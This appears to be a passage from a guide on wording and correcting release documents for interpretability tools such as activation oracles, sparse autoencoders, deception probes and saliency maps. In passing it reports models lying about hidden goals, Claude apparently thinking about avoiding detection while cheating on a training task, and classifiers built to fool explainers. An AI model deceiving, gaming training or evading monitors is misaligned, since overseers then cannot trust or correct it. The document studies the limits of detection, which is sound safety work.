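$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{step of the wording} - \text{step of the method})$$

so a claim that is weaker than its evidence scores 0, the same as a claim that matches it exactly.

### Why understating also misleads

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that language model researchers had become so wary of hype that they were making false statements about what the models couldn't do. In one of his examples, researchers in 2017 altered reading-comprehension passages in a way that fooled the best systems of the time but not people. The best of those systems scored 39 on one altered test set, and by 2019 a newer model scored 69. Yet authors continued to cite the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems".

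Analysing a model's weaknesses takes time, which makes this problem worse. Bowman drew ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, all about pretrained models. None of them covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model with a nearly identical interface scored 96%. Anyone reviewing the literature at that point would have compared the strengths of new models with the weaknesses of old ones.

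Bowman also warns about tests whose writers kept only the questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will do badly too, so their scores reveal little about their ability.

Bowman argues that understatement can easily backfire, even if it discourages reckless use. If researchers tell a company that a system understands nothing when the company can see that it works for its purposes, the company has less reason to believe their warnings that the system is biased. Understatement also leaves people unprepared for what more capable systems will do.

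The first part of this argument applies directly to interpretability tools. An auditor who has found real problems with an NLA will discount a card with an unqualified statement that its explanations are unreliable, and may then ignore the card's specific warning about motives. The second part applies less directly, because a probe or an oracle is not the system whose effects society has to prepare for. But an audit team that wrongly believes a tool doesn't work will leave it out of an audit where it could have helped.

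Bowman proposes that anyone describing a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. He doesn't ask the same for successes, because developers are likely to reproduce a success in the next generation of models but unlikely to preserve a failure. His evidence consists of examples, so it can't show how common underclaiming was in 2021, let alone how common it is in interpretability now.

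### The dispute over sycophancy

Activation oracles are a recent case where both errors are possible. In their March tests, Jakkli and colleagues also asked whether a released oracle could detect sycophancy. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, their forum post, describes this test most fully. They started with about 200 questions on which Qwen3-32B reliably changes its answer when the user hints at a preference, and from these they made ten prompts with the hint and ten without. With the hint, the model argued for the user's preferred answer in its written reasoning but never mentioned the user. The oracle read the model's activations and answered questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

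Its best AUROC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers had tested it on its own training data, so they expect that figure to be too high.

In June, Bauer and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 for the original oracle, which looks very different from the earlier near-chance result. They call the earlier result "largely a calibration artifact", caused by the oracle's tendency to answer "No". In the forum version of their work, they more cautiously describe this tendency as part of the problem.

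| | Jakkli and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B | Apparently Qwen3-8B |
| Cases | Ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference, ten without | Sycophancy task in their benchmark, from the same source dataset |
| Activations | Several positions; best result on the whole response | Written reasoning |
| What they ranked | Unclear | Difference between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" |
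| Result | AUROC of 0.60 at best | Accuracy of 0.50, AUROC of 0.83 |

The habit of answering "No" can't fully explain the disagreement unless one more thing is true. Bauer and colleagues advise testers to use AUROC in place of accuracy, but Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUROC. If they calculated it from probabilities, a general preference for "No" would hardly have mattered, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If they calculated it from the words "Yes" and "No" alone, it would reduce to

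$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - f}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of sycophantic responses for which the oracle answered "Yes" and $f$ is the same share for the other responses. An oracle that nearly always answers "No" has a $t$ and an $f$ close to 0, so its AUROC is close to 0.5 even if its probabilities separate the cases perfectly. Jakkli and colleagues don't explain which method they used.

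Chance could also account for much of the difference. If the test had only ten responses of each kind, a standard approximation gives an AUROC of 0.60 a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.85. That interval includes both 0.5 and 0.83, so a test of that size can't show whether the oracle detects sycophancy.

The 0.83 may also have been achievable without reading activations. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only the words of the responses detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the model and the type of question. The models and data were different, but the result shows that sycophantic responses can be easy to recognise from the text. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as their oracles, though they were too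 unsure of the comparison to treat it as strong evidence. Running both oracles and a text-only model on the same large set of responses, with probabilities for every answer, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

Both teams' wording is firmer in some places than their evidence. In the forum post's summary, Jakkli and colleagues give the AUROC for sycophancy as about 0.55, but in the body that figure comes from a different test, which involved predicting which answer the model would choose. The summary also omits the warning about the probe's training data, and leaving out this warning makes the oracle look worse by comparison. In the conference abstract for *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they describe the oracles as "at or near chance" on all three tasks that controlled for text inversion. Each change is small, but all of them understate the oracle's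 performance. Bauer and colleagues went from "part of the problem" in one version to "largely" in another, without a test on the original 20 prompts.

For now, an accurate entry in a release document would give both results:

On one sycophancy test, the oracle's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance, but the difference between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" ranked the responses well (AUROC 0.83). In a much smaller test with a larger model, the best AUROC was 0.60. It is not known whether the oracle does better than a language model that reads the response.

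### Incentives in both directions

Strong verbs attract publicity. A headline about reading a model's thoughts will reach more people than one about reconstructing activations from text, and the people who write announcements may not have run the experiments. Competition for users also encourages strong wording. If one company calls its SAEs state-of-the-art, a rival that reports only a reconstruction score and a list of failures may lose users even if its SAEs are better.

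Competition can also lead to underclaiming, because a new tool looks better when the old one is made to look worse. Bowman notes that people usually overclaim about their own methods and underclaim about existing ones. A team that introduces a new oracle can honestly cite the failures found in March 2026 and still mislead readers if it doesn't mention that those failures were in the original checkpoints.

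Fear of blame encourages another kind of underclaiming, the blanket caveat. "Outputs may be inaccurate and are for research purposes only" protects a team whatever goes wrong, requires no measurements, and will never prove false. If a caveat would be just as true of a different tool, it contains no information about this one. "The oracle often answers 'No' whatever the question" is worth including because it would not be true of every tool.

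A blanket caveat can also make overclaiming easier. Once writers have admitted somewhere on a page that the tool can be wrong, they may feel free to use "reveals" everywhere else, and readers have no reason to apply the caveat to those claims. Nobody has measured which of these pressures is strongest. But publicity affects headlines and opening paragraphs, while fear of blame affects the limitations section, so a single page can easily overclaim and underclaim at once.

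### Proposed checklists

In 2026, three groups proposed ways to make interpretability claims easier to audit. Joshi and colleagues offer a one-page checklist. Authors write down exactly what they measured, mark which step of the causal ladder their method and their claim each sit on, and revise if the claim is on a higher step than the method. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

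Lin and Liu want conferences to require more of authors, who would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the body of the paper, they would number their assumptions, give a test, sensitivity analysis or possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

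*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because of how the researchers had run their experiments. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and the community would gradually turn good practice into guidelines. Their early examples of such guidelines include testing on random data instead of chosen cases, and checking that the method fails on a random model. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

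All three proposals are for research, and nobody appears to have tested whether any of them leads to better claims or better-informed readers. For a model card, the most useful items are probably Joshi and colleagues' last three, since each takes only a line. None of the proposals has an equivalent of Bowman's rule for failures, so a team using one should add that rule.

### Checking a draft line by line

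A team can check a release document in an hour or two, preferably with someone who didn't write it:

1. Mark every verb that describes what the tool or the model does, including those in headings and captions. Also mark every "the" that implies there is only one, as in "the refusal feature".
2. Next to each mark, name the evidence: the test, the checkpoint, the score and the baseline.
3. If the evidence is too weak for the word, replace the word or run the missing test.
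4. Do the same for every stated limit, and add which version failed, whether a better one exists, and whether someone built the test to trick the tool.
5. Compare the card, the announcement and the paper, and correct any result that is stronger or weaker in one than in another.

| Wording | What a user may conclude | Evidence needed | Replacement without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "encodes" | The model uses this information | Changing the information changes the behaviour | "is decodable from" |
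| "detects" | It raises an alarm when it should and otherwise stays silent | Catch rate and false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, on new data | "gave higher scores to" |
| "reveals" | The output is true | Independent support for that particular output | "described", "suggested" |
| "cannot" | No version or setting works | Tests of the current version in several settings | "did not, in this test" |

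"Detects" needs particular care because a tool can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies when few false alarms are allowed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an activation oracle on eight models that lied about their hidden goals. The oracle separated lies from honest answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, however, it flagged only 18 of 282 lies (6%) by one model, and between 13% and 99% of lies by the other seven. Calling it a lie detector would be fair for some of these models, but badly wrong for at least one.

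Language models can help find wording to check. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their 1,468 gradings cost about $139, or roughly ten cents each, so a team could have several models grade every claim in a model card for a few dollars. The models disagree so often that their average grade isn't very useful, but if they disagree about a sentence, users will probably read it in different ways.

The first of three examples from real releases comes from Anthropic's announcement of NLAs: "NLAs revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection." The marked verb is "revealed", which people normally use only for things that are true. The evidence on the page is an NLA explanation from a case where the model cheated on a training task. In the previous item, Anthropic uses the same kind of evidence to write that NLAs "suggested" that models believed they were being tested. Anthropic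 also warns on the page that false claims about a model's reasoning are hard to catch. A better version would be "NLA explanations described Claude as thinking about how to avoid detection". If Anthropic has independent support for this case, it could keep the stronger verb and add the support.

The second is a line from Karvonen and colleagues inviting readers to try a demo where they can "Detect misaligned goals from activations". The evidence is a test on models that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and those of the original, and described what had changed. The team's rubric treated 2 out of 5 as a good score, which meant the answer identified the subject area of the fine-tuning data. Knowing that a model was trained on medical advice, for example, is a useful lead but isn't the same as knowing its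 goals. The team also gives no false alarm rate for harmless models. The line could become "Ask what fine-tuning changed in a model (in our tests, a good answer named the subject area of the training data)".

The third phrase, "The capability improvements are marginal", understates how much Bauer and colleagues' retrained oracles improved. Their overall benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, about a quarter of the way from the original score to a perfect one, if a perfect score is 1. Someone who uses the original oracle could reasonably read "marginal" as a reason not to switch.

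The team has reason to be cautious, because its judge models are noisy and it designed the benchmark itself. It also distinguishes capability from ease of use, which it says improved substantially, and the overall score combines the two. A user can't learn any of this from one adjective. In its conference abstract, the team calls the gains on hallucination and vagueness "modest but significant" and reports that reading several layers at once brought no substantial benefit, though in the paper it lists this as one of its four improvements. A card for the new oracle should give the two scores, explain the scale and the noise in the judging, and state which layers the released version reads.

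## Correcting the documents when a released tool proves unreliable

A release document can fit the evidence when it is published but become misleading once other people test the tool. This happened with SAEs in 2025, and earlier with truthfulness probes and several methods for explaining image and tabular models. For each case, it helps to know what the release told users, what later tests found, whether a better document could have warned people, and whether anyone later changed the original.

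### What users read about Gemma Scope in 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In its announcement, Google DeepMind compared SAEs to a microscope and said it hoped research with them would lead to safeguards against hallucination and against deception by AI agents. It was careful about the method itself, writing only that researchers "hope" an SAE will find the features a model actually uses. But the only technical weakness it described was in an older type of SAE, and it presented the new type as the remedy.

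Google DeepMind was much franker in the technical paper, where it called SAEs "an immature technique" and noted that researchers did not agree on how to measure their quality. The paper lists as open problems whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and whether they improve real tasks when compared with fair baselines. Two other details in the paper later proved important. The SAEs did worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, out of the kinds of text the team tried, probably because their training text was mostly English. The team had also trained the chat model's SAEs on ordinary documents formatted as chats, without any replies from the model.

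Someone who went straight to the weights met the microscope again, in the opening of Google DeepMind's card.

### Tests of the released SAEs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no datasets, for tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and judging grammar. For each dataset, they trained some classifiers on the model's activations and others on a small number of SAE features. They then imitated a practitioner by picking whichever method did best on validation data and using it on new examples, once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without.

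With plenty of training data, the SAE classifiers scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them among the classifiers to choose from slightly lowered the average score on new examples. They didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they did no better than ordinary classifiers when some training labels were wrong.

On eight datasets, the team also changed the test data, for example by translating it, and the SAE classifiers generally performed worse on the changed data than a plain probe did. One feature that responded to the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. A user who had seen only the label, "mentions of living rooms", would not expect that. The result on the European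 Parliament text was a possible sign of this problem, and the card could have warned users in one line: "Trained mostly on English; test a feature before using it in another language."

Google DeepMind's own researchers, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tried a task closer to safety work, detecting prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others, with prompts from different sources. A linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the training data well but lost accuracy on the new prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because SAEs are supposed to isolate concepts.

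Part of the loss happens before anyone chooses a feature, because the SAE discards some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, its AUROC on new prompts was about 0.05 lower than with the original activations. They also suspected that the chat SAEs performed worse because their training data contained no real replies. Further training on real chats closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

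These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test was unfair. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with every concept in its dictionary, might lose to a linear probe, because nobody has shown that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, a team member, replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and a growing list of technical faults, and that the size of the gap still suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

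Marks has a point about what the experiment shows about SAEs in general, but it matters less for the card. An engineer who wants to detect harmful prompts needs to know that a linear probe takes less compute and did better, whatever the reason.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE's dictionary is complete by comparing pairs of SAEs for the same model, one with a larger dictionary than the other. They counted a feature of the larger SAE as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below a threshold with every direction in the smaller one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Adding new features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information it lacked.

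In one pair of SAEs for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The team found the same pattern in two of the released Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, but had to use a lower threshold.

A bigger dictionary isn't a simple fix. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so a large SAE may replace "blue" and "square" with a single feature for "blue square". When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few less obvious things, such as words starting with a capital E. They conclude that no single size is right and that users should try several.

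The 2024 paper had already stated that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and the card could have repeated this in a sentence.

### Tests of the scores

Other researchers found that it is too easy for SAEs to score well on the usual metrics. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each SAE, a language model labeled 100 features and then used each label to judge where that feature was active.

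In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew. A control in which every token got a new random embedding each time scored close to chance, so the scoring wasn't simply broken.

The trained and random models differed in a way the scores did not capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. This is why an SAE's capability table needs to include the random-model baseline.

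*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs, including the JumpReLU design used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%.

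They also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while holding parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. In one version, each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for an ordinary SAE.

That baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of

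$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with any direction at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, as here, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training had a lot of room to put real information into the dictionary. The version with completely fixed random directions is the stricter comparison. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE of the same design, and did clearly worse at editing facts. But when the task was to detect a concept with one feature, it matched an ordinary SAE at 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck.

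Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. Neither they nor Heap and colleagues tested the published Gemma Scope weights, so a correction to the card should separate their evidence from the tests that did use those weights.

### Where SAEs still help

The teams that reported the failures also found uses for SAEs, mostly in exploring data. When Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well using punctuation alone. The team cleaned the data before the main comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the published result probably understates what the SAE contributed.

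Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a feature that seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. A vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences marked about a quarter of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on the faulty labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that both problems could be found without an SAE. An ordinary classifier also exposed the bad labels, and the sentences where a probe responds most strongly can reveal a faulty dataset. The SAE's advantage was mostly convenience, because Neuronpedia already has labels and examples for the features. These still need checking, since one feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

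Marks sees more value in using SAE features to remove a known bias from a classifier when nobody has examples that isolate it. In earlier work, he and colleagues used them to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which makes the success less impressive, but he still expects the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

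Evidence from 2026 is not much more encouraging. SAEs did not reliably help agents find a hidden motive in Anthropic's audit test, and did not help agents predict the effect of editing a prompt. The best-supported recommendation is to use an SAE to suggest ideas when the user has no labelled examples or doesn't know what to look for. Users should try a linear probe first for a property they can already label.

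### What Gemma Scope 2 changed

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, fixed some of the known faults. Google trained the chat SAEs on real replies this time and added a penalty to discourage features that are active on a large share of tokens, which are often hard to interpret. It also used Matryoshka training, which reduces feature absorption, a fault in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, so the general feature misses cases it should cover. The new suite covers every layer of models up to 27 billion parameters and includes tools that follow features across layers.

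These are real improvements, and the first follows directly from the harmful-intent experiment, but it is unclear whether they are enough. Further training on chats closed only half of the gap in that experiment, and Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't include a result for the new SAEs on the same test. Matryoshka training was also among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the artificial features, though that test was small and artificial.

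The announcement comes closest to a correction. In its opening summary, Google DeepMind writes that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", links to the reasons, and hopes that the suite will still be useful. Readers learn about the linear probes only if they follow the link, and those who don't could easily think the remark is about staffing.

The other pages give users less information. As of August 2026, Google DeepMind calls the new suite a microscope on its documentation page and tells Gemma 2 users that the original "remains available", without mentioning the negative results. On the product page, it writes that Matryoshka training helps SAEs "resolve flaws", but the sentence doesn't name them. On the new landing page, it reuses the 2024 sentence comparing the tool to a microscope, with little more than the model's name changed. In August 2026, a mirror site's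 copy of the original card also still had the 2024 sentence at the top, with no notice before it, though a mirror can lag behind the original.

Eight people published the negative results promptly and in detail on a forum, but nobody added them to the pages where people download the weights. Ignorance can't explain the omission, because seven of the eight had also written the 2024 paper.

### Truth and deception probes

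In 2022, Burns and colleagues released a way to find out which statements a model treats as true without needing any labelled answers. The method takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer. It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions opposite scores. If $p_+$ is the score for "yes" and $p_-$ the score for "no", training minimises

$$\left(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

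The first term makes the two scores add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

Truth fits this formula, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one of the two versions. If $p_+$ is 1 and $p_-$ is 0, both terms are zero, whatever the probe has detected. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this in 2023. In experiments, they added an irrelevant word to one version of each pair and a different word to the other, and the method often learned to detect the word. The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained with labels could also fail in basic ways, for instance on negated statements.

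The document could have warned users about the first problem from the start, because the problem follows from the formula. One sentence would have been enough: "The method finds a property that differs between the two answers; use labelled questions to check whether that property is truth."

Later releases were more cautious. In 2025, Apollo Research published a deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B that reached AUROCs of 0.96 or more on its tests, but the researchers wrote that this performance was insufficient for a robust defence. Natarajan and colleagues later found that the probe raised false alarms on honest responses, which supported this caution. A revised document could replace the general caution with that finding and the effect of the training instructions, so that users know what to test.

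Probes often have no single page to correct, because people read about the method and train their own. A notice on the original code would miss most of these people. The warning has to be in the training code, for example as a default test on negated statements and on honest responses, with the results printed next to the accuracy.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

Saliency maps, an older explanation tool, went through the same cycle. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map as before. They were mostly tracing edges in the image, which look convincing to people because objects have edges. The maps from other methods, including plain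 gradients, did change, so a correction declaring all saliency maps unreliable would have been wrong.

The original developers could easily have run the test themselves. Seven years later, Heap and colleagues cited it as the model for their own check on SAEs, so SAE developers had evidently not applied the lesson.

LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction by changing the inputs slightly and observing how the output changes. Many of these altered inputs don't resemble real data. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an altered input. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

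This finding matters to a regulator who uses SHAP to examine a company's model, because the company could have built the model to detect the explainer. A data scientist debugging her own model has no reason to fear this. A useful notice would read: "Do not rely on these explanations to clear a model whose owner may want to hide how it works."

### Deciding what to correct

A team needs to change its card after a critical preprint only if the finding would change what a user does. The team should also work out how directly the finding applies to its release. The tests by Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues belong in the notice for the first Gemma Scope because they used the released SAEs and bear on a common use. The experiments on random models used other SAEs, so a line under "related findings" is enough.

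A figure can also change when later papers repeat it. Lin and Liu describe the stitching result as showing that about one-third of the larger SAE's features are absent from the smaller one, but for the GPT-2 pair described above the share is 657 out of 1,536, or 43%. The share depends on which two SAEs are compared and on the threshold. A card that printed "a third of features are missing" would present a comparison between two dictionaries as a property of all SAEs. Whoever writes the notice should take the figure from the original test and state the conditions.

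The notice should go above the description of the tool, with a version number and a date. For the 2024 suite, it could read:

> In tests published in 2025, linear probes detected known properties, such as harmful intent, better than classifiers built on these SAEs, especially on new kinds of prompt. The model may have a concept even if the SAEs have no feature for it. Features may work only in English. The SAEs for the chat model were not trained on its replies, so a newer suite is preferable for work on chat behaviour where possible. The SAEs have helped researchers find faults in datasets.

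Below the notice, the card should link to the tests and to any serious reply, including, in this case, Marks's objection. The notice includes its last sentence because a correction can also understate what the tool can do.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post by the team behind the 113 datasets, is a good model for the tone of a correction. The team's earlier post had been more favourable to SAEs, and this one tells readers near the top that the results are "now substantially more negative". It explains that the team changed its mind because promising results kept disappearing once it looked harder for a strong baseline. In one case, the share of datasets on which SAE classifiers won rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the team gave ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too.

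People who used the tool before the correction need to know whether their results still stand. Most corrections leave this out, and readers have to guess. For Gemma Scope, the advice could look like this:

| Past use | Recheck? | How |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier built on SAE features | Yes | Train a linear probe on the same examples and compare the two on data from another source |
| A conclusion that the model lacks a concept | Yes | Try a wider SAE and, if there are labelled examples, a probe; withdraw the conclusion if neither is possible |
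| A feature used on text in another language | Yes | Run translated examples |
| Features used to explain how the chat model behaves | Yes | Repeat with an SAE trained on real replies |
| Interpretability scores cited as proof that features are what the model learned | Yes | Compare with SAEs for a randomised model |
| A fault in a dataset that somebody then confirmed in the data | No | The confirmation doesn't depend on the SAE |

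### Versions and copies

Hugging Face already keeps every revision of a model card at its own address. But in one old revision of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope page (bcccf5f), the latest of 22 changes is described only as "Update README.md", so a user can't tell from the description whether somebody fixed a typo or withdrew a claim. Two or three lines of history on the card itself would be more useful, giving the date, what changed, and whether the weights changed. Anyone who cites the tool could then name the version of the card they relied on.

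Many users will never return to the card. Google's card for the 4B model shows how to load an SAE through SAELens, an open-source library. The user enters the names of a release and an SAE, and the library returns the weights and their settings. A script written in 2024 can keep doing this for years. The card also points to a file where SAELens lists the releases it can load. If each entry in that file had a field for notices, the library could print a one-line notice whenever someone loaded an affected SAE. Users would then see it when they rely on the tool, which is also when the experiments on warnings showed their text.

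Demo sites also need the notice, because beginners may start there. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2 Demo* advises people new to interpretability to begin with the demo of the original suite, which is easier for them. This is sensible teaching advice, but it sends the people least likely to know about the 2025 results to the tool those results are about. A sentence about the results at the top of the older demo would fix this. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it announced that the teaching material of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would switch to the new suite, and it would be worth telling students why.

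Each copy should have one or two sentences and a link to the main card, because separate full accounts on every site will soon disagree. Even then, some copies will stay out of date. For example, Heap and colleagues' paper first circulated as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its new title describes the finding more exactly, as a fault in the scores, but Korznikov and colleagues, writing a year later, still cite it under the old title.

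### Who makes the correction

The organisation named on the release should be responsible for corrections, because individual researchers change jobs and projects. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research within a year of publishing hundreds of SAEs. That is a reasonable decision about research, but it leaves the cards without an obvious owner. A release could name a person or team mailbox for corrections, and someone to take over if the contact leaves. Adding a notice takes an hour, so a lack of research staff doesn't justify leaving it out.

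If nobody answers, other people can make many of the corrections. A member of Hugging Face's staff made the latest change on the old revision of the Gemma Scope page, so people outside the releasing team can contribute to a card. Researchers who publish a contrary test are best placed to draft the notice, since they know exactly which weights they tested. They could write it as part of the paper and submit it to the card, the library and the demo site on the day they publish. If the card's owner doesn't accept it, the maintainers of SAELens or Neuronpedia can still show it on their own pages.

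Outsiders who publish a critical test may have a rival tool to promote, so their correction notice should give the result, the conditions and the link, and should not recommend their own product. The original team should have a fixed period to reply, perhaps two weeks, and the reply should appear next to the notice.

### When to withdraw a tool

Withdrawing Gemma Scope in 2025 would have been a mistake. The weights still had good uses, and other researchers needed them to check the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues could run their tests only because the SAEs were public. Withdrawal would also have been incomplete, because Google DeepMind's licence lets anyone share copies of the weights, and those copies would have kept circulating without a warning.

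Withdrawal makes more sense when the files themselves are wrong and so of no use to anyone, for example if a team uploaded the weights for a different layer. It also makes sense when software acts on the output without a person reading it. Suppose a company publishes a probe with a fixed threshold for blocking harmful responses, and a later test shows that it misses most of them. Engineers who installed it months ago won't see a new paragraph on the card, and their monitor will keep letting harmful responses through. The company should publish a new version that stops with an error message until the user has set and tested a threshold, and it should contact known users directly.

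The decision is harder when an explainer model's statements about motives turn out to be mostly false but its statements about the text remain useful, because taking the model down would remove both. The team could instead close the public demo, where people who cannot check the output are most likely to encounter it, and remove the model from the default list in libraries. The weights could stay available under their exact version number, so that old results remain reproducible and anyone who loads them does so deliberately.

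The team should keep the tool's card at its original address, whatever else it removes, and add the date of the removal, the reason for it and the list of past uses to recheck. If the card disappears, a user with an old copy who searches for the tool will find the announcement and the news coverage, but no explanation of why the tool was taken down.
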